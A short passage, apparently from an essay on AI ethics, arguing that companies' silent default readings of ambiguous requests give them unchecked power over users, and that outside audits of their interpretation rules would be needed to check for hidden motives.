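The objection to uncontrolled power is stronger for default readings, because a company can change how its assistant reads a common request for millions of people, and even a watchful user may be unable to detect the change. Developers also have less excuse than pension planners, because an assistant can often ask the user what they meant. Naming the other email would remove much of the objection to a silent reading, but it would not reveal whether the company had a motive of its own. To check that, outsiders would need to see the company's rules for ambiguous requests and test whether its assistant follows them.
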